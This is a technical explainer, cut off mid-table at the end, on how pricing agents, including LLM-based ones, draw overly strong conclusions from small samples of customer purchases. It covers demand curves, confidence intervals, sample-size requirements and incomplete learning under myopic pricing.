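# How Autonomous Pricing Agents Overgeneralize from Small Samples of Customer Behavior

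## Setting a price while demand is still unknown

A pricing agent is software that sets prices without a person approving each one. It must estimate what customers will pay, and for a new product its best evidence is often its own sales. Researchers in operations research, the mathematical study of business decisions, call this problem dynamic pricing and learning. An agent overgeneralizes when it draws a stronger or broader conclusion about customers than its sales data support.

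Suppose a small shop's pricing agent offers cans of soda at $3 on the first day and sells three. The agent infers that customers will pay $3.50 and raises the price.

The three sales establish only that whoever bought those cans was willing to pay at least $3. The agent has assumed everything else. Nobody has yet seen a price of $3.50, and the same buyers might have walked away at $3.10. The agent has also assumed that the next customers will resemble these ones, though one thirsty person may have bought all three cans, and that tomorrow will resemble today. Finally, it has assumed that a price some people accept is a better price, but $3.50 brings in more money than $3 only if the shop keeps more than six of every seven buyers.

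### From willingness to pay to the best price

A customer's willingness to pay is the highest price at which that customer would buy. *The Power of Two Choices in Dynamic Pricing* (Dai, Lin and Slivkins, 2026) sets out the standard model, in which each customer arrives with such a value in mind and buys if it is at least as high as the posted price. The seller never sees this value, only whether the customer bought.

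The demand curve, D(p), gives the share of customers who would buy at each price p, or the quantity the seller can expect to sell. In this model it never rises as the price rises, because anyone who would pay $3.50 would also pay $3. A seller who knows only the demand at $3 can therefore conclude that demand at $3.50 is somewhere between zero and that amount.

Expected revenue is the price times the demand at that price, R(p) = p × D(p), and the revenue-maximizing price is the one that makes this product largest. Suppose the demand curve is a straight line, D(p) = a − bp, where a is the number of cans the shop would hand out at a price of zero and b is the number of sales it loses with each extra dollar. Then

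R(p) = p(a − bp) = ap − bp²

The slope of this function is a − 2bp, which is positive at low prices, negative at high ones, and zero at the best price, p = a/(2b). Keskin and Zeevi (2014), in *Dynamic Pricing with an Unknown Demand Model*, arrive at the same price but write it as −α/(2β) because their demand slope β is negative. They set the product's cost to zero, which changes nothing essential if we read each price as an amount above cost.

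Suppose nine people a day come to the fridge wanting a can, and the most they will pay is spread evenly from nothing to $4.50. Each extra dollar on the price drives away two of them, so D(p) = 9 − 2p. At $3 the shop sells three cans a day on average, as it did on the first day, and takes $9. The best price is 9/(2 × 2) = $2.25, at which it sells 4.5 cans and takes about $10.13. At $3.50 it sells two cans and takes $7, so the agent has moved the price the wrong way. Raising the price would still be a mistake if each can cost the shop $1 wholesale. With a straight-line demand curve, the best price rises by half the cost, here to $2.75, which is below $3.

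Suppose instead that only 4.5 people a day want a can, and the most they would pay is spread evenly between $0 and $9, so that D(p) = 4.5 − 0.5p. The shop still sells three cans a day at $3, but the best price is now $4.50, so the agent was right to raise the price, though it had no evidence for doing so.

| Price | Steep curve, 9 − 2p: cans a day | Revenue | Flat curve, 4.5 − 0.5p: cans a day | Revenue |
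|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.25 | 4.5 | $10.13 | 3.38 | $7.59 |
| $3.00 | 3 | $9.00 | 3 | $9.00 |
| $3.50 | 2 | $7.00 | 2.75 | $9.63 |
| $4.50 | 0 | $0 | 2.25 | $10.13 |

The first day's sales log would look the same under both curves. Counting the people who opened the fridge and left without a can would help to tell the curves apart, but the log doesn't record them. Even "three cans a day" is a guess, because one day with three sales fits a wide range of daily averages.

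So a seller who prefers one curve to the other after the first day must be relying on its prior, meaning what it believed about demand before seeing its own sales. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) studies the simplest case, in which the seller knows that one of two demand curves is true and assigns a probability to each. After each customer, the seller uses Bayes' rule to shift probability toward whichever curve made the observed outcome more likely. In one of the paper's examples, the chance of a sale at price p is 1.4 − 0.9p under one curve and 0.8 − 0.3p under the other, flatter curve. At a price of 1.30, those chances are 23% and 41%. A seller who starts at even odds should put 64% on the flatter curve if the first customer buys at that price, and 43% if the customer refuses. But a seller who started with only 10% on the flatter curve should put about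 17% on it after the same sale, so the two sellers still disagree widely.

Researchers score a pricing method by its regret, the expected revenue it loses compared with a seller who knew the demand curve from the start. If the steep curve is the true one, the informed seller earns $10.13 a day and the agent earns $7 at $3.50, so thirty days at that price add up to about $94 of regret. Harrison and colleagues divide regret by the informed seller's average revenue per period, which converts it to lost time, in this case a little over nine of the thirty days. Dai and colleagues suggest reading regret as the amount a firm would pay to know the demand curve in advance, for instance through market research.

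Under straight-line demand, the daily loss equals b times the square of the distance from the best price. A price that is off by 20 cents therefore costs the seller four times as much as one that is off by 10. Because small errors cost little, the seller should weigh this loss when deciding how much to spend on finding the best price exactly. Computing regret requires knowing the true demand curve, so it is more useful in theorems and simulations than in a working shop.

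### Learning and earning

With only a sales log, the agent could charge $3 for another month and estimate demand at $3 very well, but still not know which of the two curves it faces. Keskin and Zeevi describe banks in this position. A bank keeps its interest rate on many consumer loans fixed for long periods, so it knows the average response to that rate with high confidence but may be quite uncertain how borrowers would respond to any other.

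To find out more, the agent has to charge a different price, and some prices are more informative than others. At $4.50, the steep curve predicts no sales and the flat curve predicts more than two a day, so a couple of days would nearly settle which is right. But if the steep curve is right, the shop earns nothing on those days. A test at $3.50 would bring in $7 a day even then, but the curves predict 2 and 2.75 cans at that price, and because daily sales vary, it would take many more days to tell them apart. The seller faces a trade-off between learning and earning, because the most informative prices are often not the ones that bring in the most money now.

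Pricing differs from fitting a curve to a fixed data set because the seller generates the data as it goes, and each price it charges determines what it can observe next. Rawat (2026) notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that such a seller learns from real customers instead of a simulator, so a bad price loses revenue today and may also affect the customer relationship.

The usual estimate of a demand line's slope divides by the sum of squared differences between each past price and the average past price. If the shop has only ever charged $3, that sum is zero and the slope can't be estimated. If it has charged $2.95 and $3.05, the slope can be estimated, but small chance variations in sales can change the estimate a lot. Having more customers makes the estimate more reliable, and so does a wider gap between prices, which the seller can choose.

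In *Dynamic Pricing and Learning*, den Boer argues that sellers should generally treat estimating demand and choosing prices as one task. The price that looks best under the current estimate may do little to improve the next estimate, so it can be worth giving up some revenue now to set better prices later.

Raising the shop's price to $3.50 at least gives the agent a second price to learn from. If the steep demand curve is correct, average sales will fall from three cans a day to two. That drop is the hint the agent needs, but with sales this low, an ordinary slow day looks the same.

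### Statistical algorithms and LLM pricing agents

A statistical pricing algorithm stores what it has learned as numbers. In a conventional routine that Keskin and Zeevi describe, the seller estimates a demand model from past sales, charges the price that would be best if the estimate were exactly right, and re-estimates the next time the price needs changing. Other algorithms keep a running average of profit for each price they have tried, along with a count of the trials, and don't model demand. A person can open either kind of program and see its current estimate and how many sales it is based on, though the program may not use the estimate wisely.

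An LLM pricing agent uses a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to set prices. Firms have begun to use generative AI for this. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) mentions Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu as adopters. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites Project Vend, in which Anthropic let its model Claude set prices in a small real shop.

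Judging by the experiments of Fish and colleagues, such an agent works roughly as follows. In every selling period, a program sends the model a new prompt that states the goal of maximizing long-run profit and gives the unit cost. The prompt lists the prices that all sellers charged over the last 100 periods, along with the agent's own sales and profit, but omits the demand curve, which the agent has to discover. Because the model keeps no memory between calls, the prompt also includes the model's notes from the previous call, labelled as plans and insights. The model explains its reasoning, writes new notes and chooses a price. Customers respond, the program adds the result to the log, and the cycle repeats. Keppo and colleagues use much the same arrangement for a seller without rivals. Their model receives the log and the latest strategy, and returns a price, a rationale and a revised strategy.

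Nothing in this cycle requires the program to calculate a demand estimate. The model may calculate one in its written reasoning, but it doesn't have to, and it need not use the same method each time. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) contrasts LLM agents with standard learning algorithms, which compress their history into statistics such as averages and confidence bounds and update them by a fixed rule. An LLM agent has no such compact rule. How it learns depends partly on the prompt, the form in which it receives its history and notes, and how often the program consults it. Two shops running the same model could therefore have agents that learn differently.

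An agent's notes deserve particular attention when sales are few, because they can separate a conclusion from its evidence. If the model writes "Customers will pay $3.50" without recording that this rests on three cans sold at $3, the next prompt will include the claim without that evidence. In a setup like that of Fish and colleagues, the note can remain after those three sales have dropped out of the 100-period log. When Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in their simulations and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the agent set substantially higher prices. They were studying competition between sellers, not inference from small samples, but the result shows that the contents of an agent's notes can change the prices it sets.

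An LLM also brings a prior that no one in the shop wrote down. Keppo and colleagues observe that training texts include textbook treatments of competition, and that a model may draw on these without instruction. It can presumably draw on knowledge of what a can of soda usually costs in the same way. This knowledge can be an advantage, since a seller who already has a fair idea of soda prices needs fewer sales to settle on a good one. It also makes the agent harder to judge. When the agent confidently sets a price of $3.50, it might be relying on three sales, on general knowledge of what shops charge, or on a mixture that its written explanation doesn't accurately describe.

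Charging $3.50 isn't necessarily a mistake. A seller who tries it for a few days, ready to go back to the old price, risks some revenue to learn about demand. The agent in the shop goes wrong by recording a conclusion about demand before testing it. Both sellers charge the same price, so the difference shows only in what they record and how they react to the next few customers.

Statistics gives fairly exact answers about what a seller can conclude from a handful of sales. Only experiments on LLM pricing agents can show whether they conclude more than that.

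## What a few purchases reveal about willingness to pay

A customer who buys is willing to pay at least the posted price, and one who declines is willing to pay less, but neither decision shows the most that customer would pay. Someone who buys a can for $3 might have paid $3.05 or $30, and someone who declines might have paid $2.99 or nothing. Statisticians call such data censored, and serving more customers at $3 doesn't remove the censoring.

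### What the log leaves out

The soda shop's log lists only buyers. Three sales could come from three visitors or from three hundred, so the buying rate, meaning the share of visitors who buy at the posted price, could be 100% or 1%. *Model-Free Assortment Pricing with Transaction Data* (2021) makes the general point that to estimate the distribution of willingness to pay, a seller needs to know what fraction of visitors bought nothing at each past price. An online store can count visitors through page views, but the soda shop would need something like a sensor on the fridge door.

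Stockouts censor the data a second time. If the fridge held only three cans, it sold three whether three people wanted one or thirty did. No sales are recorded after the cans run out, and an agent that doesn't know about the stock may mistake those hours for customers refusing the price. To avoid this, the shop has to record when the cans ran out and exclude the hours after that.

Repeat buyers cause a subtler error. If one person bought all three cans, the log has three rows but the seller has data on only one customer. Standard formulas treat every row as a separate customer, so they overstate how much the seller knows.

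### An interval for four customers

Suppose the shop did count its visitors, and three of the four people who looked at the cans at $3 bought some. The observed buying rate is 75%, but with only four people, the rate among all possible customers could be quite different.

A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that covers the true value in at least 95% of cases. For a buying rate, the exact version (often called the Clopper–Pearson interval) works by ruling out true rates that would make the observed result too unlikely. The lower end is the rate p at which three or more buyers out of four would turn up only 2.5% of the time:

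4p³(1 − p) + p⁴ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.194

The upper end is the rate at which three or fewer buyers would turn up only 2.5% of the time:

1 − p⁴ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.994

The interval runs from about 19% to 99%. The more familiar formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, gives 33% to 117%. A buying rate can't exceed 100%. The formula gives an impossible result here because it relies on a bell-curve approximation that needs many more than four customers.

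At $3, the soda shop's steep demand curve gives a buying rate of one third, and the flat curve gives two thirds. Both rates lie well inside the interval. The data lean toward the flat curve, because three buyers out of four visitors are four times as likely at a rate of two thirds as at one third. A seller who started at even odds should raise the probability of the flat curve to 80%, while one who started at 10% should raise it to about 31%. Counting the one visitor who left helps distinguish the curves, but it doesn't settle which is right.

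If one person bought all three cans, the shop has seen only one buyer out of two people, and the exact interval widens to 1%–99%. Even three buyers out of three give an interval from 29% to 100%.

The 95% confidence interval for the share of customers who would buy at a given price narrows slowly as the sample grows. With 30 buyers out of 40 it is about 59% to 87%, and with 300 out of 400 it is about 70% to 79%, so ten times as many customers make it only about three times narrower. These figures assume a fixed price and a sample size set in advance. An agent that recomputes the interval after every sale and changes its price based on the result needs wider intervals.

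### How many customers it takes to compare two prices

Suppose half of visitors would buy a product at $3.00 and 40% would buy it at $3.50. The seller doesn't know these rates and plans a test that shows one price to half the participants and the other price to the rest. It wants a 5% significance level, meaning the test would wrongly report a difference 5% of the time if the two rates were equal. It also wants 80% power, meaning the test would detect a difference 80% of the time if the true rates were 50% and 40%.

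A single yes-or-no decision with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at $3.00 and 0.24 at $3.50. With n customers at each price, the standard error of the difference between the two observed rates is √((0.25 + 0.24)/n). At 5% significance the seller reports a difference only when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The observed gap clears that bar 80% of the time if the true gap lies another 0.84 standard errors above it, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its center. So the true gap of 0.10 has to equal 2.80 standard errors, and solving for n gives

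n = 2.80² × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.10² ≈ 385 customers per price

All this establishes is that fewer people buy at the higher price, which the seller could have guessed. What it needs to know is which price earns more. Revenue per visitor is $1.50 at $3.00 and $1.40 at $3.50, a gap of 10 cents. A visitor brings in either nothing or the full price, so the variance of revenue is the price squared times p(1 − p): 9 × 0.25 = 2.25 at $3.00 and 12.25 × 0.24 = 2.94 at $3.50. Then

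n = 2.80² × (2.25 + 2.94) / 0.10² ≈ 4,070 customers per price

Comparing revenues takes over ten times as many customers as comparing buying rates because the higher price makes up for most of the lost buyers. The buying rate falls by a fifth, but revenue falls by only a fifteenth, and the required sample grows with the inverse square of the gap. At nine visitors a day, the soda shop would need about 86 days to compare buying rates and almost two and a half years to compare revenues, which is the more useful test.

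Both calculations assume that the product costs the seller nothing. The answer changes a good deal when it doesn't.

| Unit cost | Profit per visitor at $3.00 | Profit per visitor at $3.50 | Customers per price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1.50 | $1.40 | about 4,070 |
| $1 | $1.00 | $1.00 | no number is enough |
| $2 | $0.50 | $0.60 | about 620 |

At a cost of $1, the two prices are equally good. At $2, the higher price is better, and the test is shorter because profit per sale varies less than revenue does.

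A seller who picks whichever price did better in a short test will often choose the wrong one. With 20 customers at each price and no unit cost, the worse price, $3.50, brings in more money than $3.00 about four times in ten. With 385 customers at each price, this still happens about one time in five. The mistake costs 10 cents a visitor, so a small shop may reasonably accept the risk.

### What one known willingness to pay is worth

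Theorists distinguish value samples, which show a customer's exact willingness to pay, from pricing queries, which show only whether the customer bought at one price. Sellers rarely get value samples, which come mainly from auctions designed so that bidders do best by bidding what the item is worth to them. Roughgarden (2014) mentions in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design* that Yahoo used past bids to set minimum prices in its keyword auctions.

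A value sample is much more informative than a sale because it shows what the customer would have done at every price. In the two-price test, a seller who knew each visitor's willingness to pay could work out what that visitor would have brought in at both prices. The lower price loses 50 cents on each of the 40% who would pay $3.50 or more, gains $3 on each of the 10% whose limit lies between the two prices, and makes no difference for everyone else. The average is still 10 cents per visitor in favor of $3.00, but the variance of the difference is only 0.99, so about 780 visitors are enough to show which price brings in more, compared with more than 8,100 in total otherwise.

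The simplest rule for a seller with a single value sample is to charge the next customer exactly that amount. If yesterday's customer would have paid at most $3, today's price is $3. For a broad family of demand curves that economists call regular, this rule earns on average at least half of what the best price would earn.

To define "regular", let F(v) be the share of customers whose willingness to pay is below v, and f(v) the density of customers at v. The distribution is regular if the quantity

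v − (1 − F(v)) / f(v)

never falls as v rises. This quantity is the extra revenue from lowering the price just enough to win the customers at v, after subtracting what the seller loses by charging everyone else a little less. So regularity means that each further slice of customers won by a price cut adds no more revenue than the slice before it. If we plot revenue per visitor against the share of visitors who buy, the curve is concave, rising to a single peak or plateau and then falling, with no second hump. Roughgarden's intuitive version is that the tail of the distribution is no heavier than a power law: very high values can exist, but they have to become rare quickly enough.

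*Are Two (Samples) Really Better Than One?* (Babaioff, Gonczarowski and colleagues, 2018) recounts a short proof of the one-half result by Dhangwatnotai, Roughgarden and Yan.

1. Pick a customer at random and charge the next one that customer's willingness to pay. The share of people who would buy at this price is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1.
2. The average revenue is therefore the area under the curve of revenue against the share who buy.
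3. A concave curve lies above the triangle that joins its peak to the two bottom corners. That triangle has a base of 1 and the height of the best revenue, so its area is half the best revenue.

Under the soda shop's steep curve, a share q of visitors buys at a price of 4.5(1 − q), so revenue per visitor is 4.5q(1 − q). This peaks at $1.125 and averages $0.75 across the customers the seller might sample. Setting the price at one sampled customer's willingness to pay therefore earns, on average, two thirds of the best revenue, or $6.75 a day against $10.13. The flat curve gives the same two thirds. On the steep curve, a seller who sampled someone willing to pay 50 cents would earn only $4 a day.

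*Making the Most of Your Samples* (Huang, Mansour and Roughgarden, 2014) proves that no fixed rule based on one sample can guarantee more than half the best revenue for all regular distributions. Picking the price partly at random helps, but Babaioff and colleagues report an improvement of only about five billionths of the best revenue. The guarantee improves more if the distribution has a monotone hazard rate (MHR), meaning that f(v)/(1 − F(v)) never falls as v rises. In other words, as the price rises, the fraction of remaining buyers the seller loses by adding another cent never shrinks. Evenly spread values, as in the soda shop, satisfy this condition. For MHR distributions, Huang and colleagues guarantee 58.9% of the best revenue by charging a fixed fraction of the sampled value, and they show that no fixed one-sample rule can guarantee more than about 68%. The survey *Robustness in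 Mechanism Design* (2026) reports that the same triangle argument also works for auctions of several identical items, where using one sampled value as the minimum price keeps at least half the best revenue.

The distribution of real customers' willingness to pay is not always regular. Huang and colleagues note that mixing common distributions can break the condition, and a shop that serves both students and office workers has such a mixture. Feng and Jin (2024), in *Beyond Regularity*, show that even a small change can break it. The exponential distribution is a textbook MHR case, but it stops being regular if everyone who would have paid less than 1 is willing to pay exactly 1 instead. They propose a wider family, called quasi-regular, that includes this example. A distribution is quasi-regular if the triangle under any point on its revenue curve stays below the curve. The one-half proof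 needs only this property, so the guarantee still holds for quasi-regular distributions.

Some assumption about the distribution of buyers' values is necessary, however. Suppose one visitor in a thousand would pay $1,000 for an item and nobody else would pay anything. The best price is $1,000, which brings in an average of $1 a visitor. A seller with 20 value samples will see 20 zeros about 98% of the time, and those zeros don't show whether the rare buyer would pay $1,000 or $1 million. Any finite set of samples will almost certainly miss a buyer who is rare enough. Roughgarden concludes that without assumptions about the distribution, no finite number of samples guarantees any meaningful share of the best revenue. An agent that draws a conclusion from a few customers is therefore assuming something about the customers it hasn't seen, whether or not it states the assumption.

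### A second sample, and many more

With two value samples, the natural rule is to charge whichever amount would have earned more from those two customers. If they would pay at most $2 and $3, charging $2 sells to both and earns $4, while charging $3 sells to one and earns $3, so the seller charges $2. If they would pay at most $1 and $3, the seller charges $3. In general, the seller charges the higher amount when it is at least double the lower one.

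Babaioff and colleagues show that this rule guarantees strictly more than half the best revenue for every regular distribution, but they couldn't extend the proof to compare two samples with three. The proof was difficult partly because a second sample can lower the seller's revenue for some customer populations. In their example, every price from 1 to 10 earns the same revenue. A tenth of customers would pay 10 or more, and their limits all fall in a narrow band just above 10. Raising the price within that band loses buyers quickly, so a price drawn from it earns about half the best revenue on average. With one sample, the seller's price lands in the band a tenth of the time, and the seller earns about 95% of the best revenue overall. With two samples, the seller is more likely to see a limit in the band, and the rule chooses that high price whenever the other customer's limit is about 5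 or less, so average revenue falls to about 92% of the best.

More data can lower average revenue when the seller charges whichever price looks best in a tiny sample. An agent that raises its price after one customer pays a lot makes the same kind of error.

Let ε be the fraction of the best revenue that the seller is willing to lose, so that ε = 0.1 means earning at least 90% of it. Huang and colleagues show that the number of value samples needed grows like 1/ε^1.5 for MHR distributions and 1/ε³ for regular distributions, up to logarithmic factors. Going from 90% to 99% of the best revenue takes about 32 times as many samples in the MHR case and about 1,000 times as many in the regular case. If the seller assumes only that every customer's limit lies between 1 and some known H, the number grows like H/ε². In *Query-Sample Tradeoffs for Revenue Maximization*, Jin, Tang and colleagues (2026)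 removed the remaining logarithmic dependence on 1/ε for MHR and regular distributions, so those growth rates are now exact.

The MHR figure is surprising because it is lower than the roughly 1/ε² samples needed to estimate the revenue of even one fixed price to within a fraction ε. A seller can therefore find a nearly best price before it knows accurately what any price earns. Huang and colleagues explain that errors at neighboring prices tend to go in the same direction. If a sample contains too many low-value customers, it understates revenue at both $3.00 and $3.10, so their ranking stays the same. The same effect cut the number of visitors needed in the two-price test from 8,100 to 780.

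### When the seller sees only yes or no

A shop that posts a price learns only whether a customer buys at that price. Each such observation is a pricing query. *Pricing Query Complexity of Revenue Maximization* (Paes Leme, Sivan and colleagues, 2021) shows that, for regular distributions, one value sample, meaning the exact amount a customer would pay, guarantees half the best revenue, while one pricing query guarantees no fraction of it, whatever price the seller picks. If the customer buys at $3, the best price might be $3 or $3,000, and if the customer refuses, it might be $2.90 or a tenth of a cent.

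Jin and colleagues prove the stronger result that no finite number of queries is enough if the seller has no idea of the scale of customers' limits, even when those limits are evenly spread between zero and some unknown maximum. Their proof starts with an imaginary market in which customers refuse every price above zero. Any pricing algorithm that makes a limited number of queries will try only finitely many prices there before settling on a final one. In a real market whose maximum is lower than every positive price among these, customers also refuse them all, so the algorithm behaves exactly as before and ends up earning nothing.

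One value sample fixes this by giving the seller a rough scale. *Pricing Query Complexity of Multiplicative Revenue Approximation* (Tang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) shows that if one customer from a regular distribution would pay s, then with probability 1 − δ there is a nearly best price between about δs and s/(δε), ignoring constant factors. For a sampled value of $3, with δ and ε both at 0.1, the range is about 30 cents to $300, which is too wide to set a price from but tells the seller where to start querying. Rough market knowledge, such as what soda usually costs, can do the same job and gives a much narrower range. For regular distributions, Jin and colleagues find that adding a few more value samples after the first doesn't change how the number of queries grows.

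#### Searching with confidence intervals

Within a known range, Paes Leme and colleagues first show how to find the median willingness to pay, the price at which half of customers buy. Their algorithm is a binary search, which repeatedly halves the range that might contain the answer:

1. Charge the midpoint of the current range to one customer after another, and count how many buy.
2. After each customer, compute a confidence interval for the buying rate at that price.
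3. Once the interval no longer contains 50%, discard half of the range. If fewer than half of customers buy, the median lies below the midpoint, and otherwise it lies above.
4. Reset the counts and repeat at the new midpoint.

The algorithm needs few customers to test a price far from the median and many to test one close to it. Suppose the soda shop starts with a range from $0 to $8 and the steep curve is the true one, so the median is $2.25. At the first midpoint, $4, only 11% of visitors buy, and six refusals in a row are enough to push an ordinary exact 95% interval below 50%. At the next midpoint, $2, 56% buy, and telling that from 50% takes roughly 300 visitors.

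The published algorithm needs wider intervals because it checks them after every customer and has to be right at every step. Its constants are also very conservative. With a 5% chance of failure, its stopping rule as written would require nearly 12,000 visitors at $4 before it dropped the upper half of the range. These constants make proofs easier but are unsuitable for a real shop. The theorems are useful for showing how the number of customers needed grows as the seller demands more precision.

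Finding the best price is harder than finding the median, because sales at one price show whether that price is above or below the median but not whether it is above or below the best price. To learn that, the seller has to compare revenue at several prices. Revenue could still be much higher somewhere between two tested prices, but Paes Leme and colleagues prove that for regular distributions, if revenue is nearly equal at four evenly spaced prices, it can't be much higher anywhere between them. Their algorithm uses this result to rule out parts of the price range, keeping at most three candidate intervals at a time.

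The table gives their results for how many customers the seller needs, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Prices range from 0 to 1. For the best price, ε is the revenue per customer the seller is willing to lose. For the median, ε is the error in the share of customers who buy.

| What the seller wants to learn | Assumption about customers | Pricing queries | Value samples |
|---|---|---|---|
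| Median willingness to pay | none | 1/ε² | 1/ε² |
| Best price | MHR | 1/ε² | 1/ε^1.5 |
| Best price | regular | 1/ε² | 1/ε² |
| Best price | values between 0 and 1 only | 1/ε³ | 1/ε² |
| Whole demand curve | regular | between 1/ε^2.5 and 1/ε³ | 1/ε² |
| Whole demand curve | values between 0 and 1 only | 1/ε³ | 1/ε² |

Paes Leme and colleagues gave only an upper limit on the number of value samples needed to find the best price under regularity. Dai and colleagues have since proved that this limit can't be lowered.

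For regular distributions, then, customers' yes-or-no purchase decisions are asymptotically about as useful as their exact values, provided that the seller chooses its prices well. Without regularity, the seller needs more customers if it sees only purchase decisions. It has to test every multiple of ε, because revenue might spike at any one of them, and each test takes about 1/ε² customers. At ε = 0.05, that is 20 prices with about 400 customers each, or 8,000 in total. If the seller could see exact values, about 400 customers would be enough, because each value shows whether that customer would buy at each of the 20 prices.

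The regular case also looks easier here than in Huang and colleagues' result, where the number of samples grew like 1/ε³, because the two papers measure error differently. Losing 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 is modest if the best price earns 0.5, but if the best price earns only 0.04, every price is within 0.05 of the best. Tang and colleagues therefore measure the loss as a fraction of the best revenue, as Huang and colleagues do. With that measure, and one value sample to set the scale, Jin and colleagues find that the number of queries grows like 1/ε² for MHR distributions and 1/ε³ for regular ones.

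The extra data is needed for prices at which few people buy. A seller needs about 385 visitors to estimate a buying rate of 50% to within a tenth of its value, but about 38,000 to estimate a rate of 1% with the same relative accuracy. Under regularity alone, the best price may be one that very few people accept. Under MHR, at least 37% of customers buy at the best price, so the seller can ignore prices that hardly anyone accepts.

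### Pricing from a well-measured buying rate

A seller that has long charged a single price, like the banks with their fixed loan rates, at least knows accurately what share of customers buy at that price. *Optimal Pricing with a Single Point* (Allouah, Bahamou and Besbes, 2021) calculates how much of the best possible revenue such a seller can guarantee. If half of customers buy at the old price, a suitable price earns at least 85% of the best revenue for every MHR distribution and 50% for every regular one. If only 1% buy, the guarantee is still about 47% for MHR distributions and 18% for regular ones.

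Under their rule for regular distributions, a seller keeps the old price if more than half of customers buy at it, charges five sixths of it if a third buy, and charges two thirds of it if a quarter buy. In the soda shop, a seller who measured a buying rate of two thirds at $3 (the flat curve) would stay at $3 and earn 89% of the best revenue. A seller who measured one third (the steep curve) would cut the price to $2.50 and earn 99%.

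The rule never raises the price. Every buyer at $3 might be willing to pay no more than $3, so always charging any one higher price guarantees no revenue. But if 75% of customers buy, the product may be far too cheap, and keeping the old price guarantees only 25% of the best possible revenue for regular distributions. Allouah and colleagues show that a seller can raise the guarantee to 41% by choosing the price at random, charging about the old price half the time and various higher prices otherwise.

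These guarantees assume that the seller knows the buying rate exactly. With three buyers out of four, the soda shop can't tell whether the rule would keep the price at $3 or cut it, because the 95% confidence interval for the buying rate extends from 19% to 99%.

In *Fast Revenue Maximization*, Bahamou, Besbes and Mouchtaki (2024) tested how much data a seller needs when it has tried several prices and knows the range of the most that customers will pay. They simulated noisy buying rates and adjusted them to fit a possible demand curve, for instance by removing any case where more people seemed to buy at a higher price. They then computed the pricing policy with the best worst-case guarantee. With three test prices, about 25 yes-or-no decisions per price brought the guarantee within 10% of what exact buying rates would allow. With nine prices, reaching that level took about 50 decisions per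 price without further assumptions, and about 100 when the method also assumed regularity.

Those numbers are far below the 4,070 customers per price in the two-price test, but they apply to an easier problem. Bahamou and colleagues measure how close the seller gets to the best guarantee possible with three or nine price points, and that guarantee may be well below the best revenue. A few dozen customers at each of a few well-spaced prices are often enough to avoid a very bad price, but finding the better of two good prices can take thousands.

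## How a seller can stop learning at the wrong price

The tests described so far depend on the seller choosing prices in order to learn from them, which many sellers don't do. They estimate demand, charge the price that looks best and then re-estimate, a routine researchers call myopic or greedy pricing. Keskin and Zeevi cite a 2003 Boston Consulting Group report that found this routine common in many industries and price experiments rare.

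A myopic seller's beliefs about demand can stop improving before it finds the best price, even though it collects more data with every customer. Economists call this incomplete learning.

### Giving up on a good price

Michael Rothschild brought the problem into economics in 1974. In his model, a seller chooses from a finite set of prices, like a gambler choosing among slot machines, and learns nothing about the other prices by selling at one.

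Suppose the soda shop knows that it earns an average of $1.50 per visitor at $3. It has never charged $3.50, and it considers every buying rate at that price, from 0% to 100%, equally likely. It therefore expects half of visitors to buy, which would bring in $1.75 per visitor, so a myopic shop tries $3.50. If the first visitor refuses, Bayes' rule lowers the expected buying rate to one third and the expected revenue to $1.17, and the shop returns to $3. If half of all visitors would in fact pay $3.50, there is a 50% chance that the shop drops this better price after one customer. It then never returns to $3.50, because sales at $3 don't change its estimate for $3.50.

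A shop that cared about future revenue would test for longer, but not forever. Rothschild's seller discounts the future, counting a dollar in the next period as a fixed fraction of a dollar today. A test costs money now and pays off later, so after enough refusals even this seller should stop. If it stops after five refusals in a row, it has about a 3% chance of abandoning a price that half of visitors would pay. Rothschild showed that a seller following the best possible policy has a positive probability of failing to identify the best price.

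### Two demand curves that cross

In 1984 Andrew McLennan showed that a seller can fail to learn the true demand curve even without Rothschild's short list of prices. His seller can charge any price in a range, so it can test small changes that lose little revenue, and a sale at one price usually gives some information about nearby prices. The seller knows that one of two straight-line demand curves is true and maximizes discounted revenue. For some pairs of curves, the optimal policy still leaves the seller uncertain forever with positive probability.

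His result depends on a price at which the two curves cross. Both curves predict the same sales there, so a seller charging that price can't learn which curve is true. Harrison and colleagues call it an uninformative price and studied what happens to a myopic seller near it. Their main example is the earlier pair of curves, where the chance of a sale at price p is 1.4 − 0.9p on the steep curve and 0.8 − 0.3p on the flat one. The best price is 1.4/1.8 ≈ 0.78 if the steep curve is true and 0.8/0.6 ≈ 1.33 if the flat one is. At a price of 1, both give a 50% chance of a sale.

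Suppose the seller starts at even odds and sells to one customer at 1.4. The chance of that sale was 14% under the steep curve and 38% under the flat one, so the probability of the flat curve rises to

0.5 × 0.38 / (0.5 × 0.38 + 0.5 × 0.14) ≈ 73%

If the seller instead makes the sale at a price of 1, the calculation is

0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 50%

The seller's belief hasn't changed, and a refusal at a price of 1 wouldn't change it either. Even a thousand customers at that price would give the seller no evidence about which demand curve is true.

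A myopic seller has no particular wish to charge 1, but its own routine can lead it there. Let q be the probability it puts on the flat curve. Averaging the two curves with these weights gives an expected chance of a sale of (1.4 − 0.6q) − (0.9 − 0.6q)p, and the price that maximizes expected revenue is

p = (1.4 − 0.6q) / (1.8 − 1.2q)

At q = 2/3, the averaged curve is 1 − 0.5p and the best price is 1. A seller with that belief charges 1, learns nothing and so charges 1 again. Harrison and colleagues call this combination of price and belief an indeterminate equilibrium.

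The seller is now charging a compromise price of 1, which is not the best price under either curve. It brings in 0.5 per customer, while the best price would bring in 0.544 under the steep curve and 0.533 under the flat one. From then on, the seller loses about 8% of the best possible revenue on every customer if the curve is steep and 6% if it is flat.

### How often the seller gets stuck

A seller who starts with a different belief can still move toward 2/3. The table shows how one customer changes a myopic seller's belief.

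| Belief in the flat curve | Price charged | Chance of a sale: steep, flat | Belief after a sale | Belief after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
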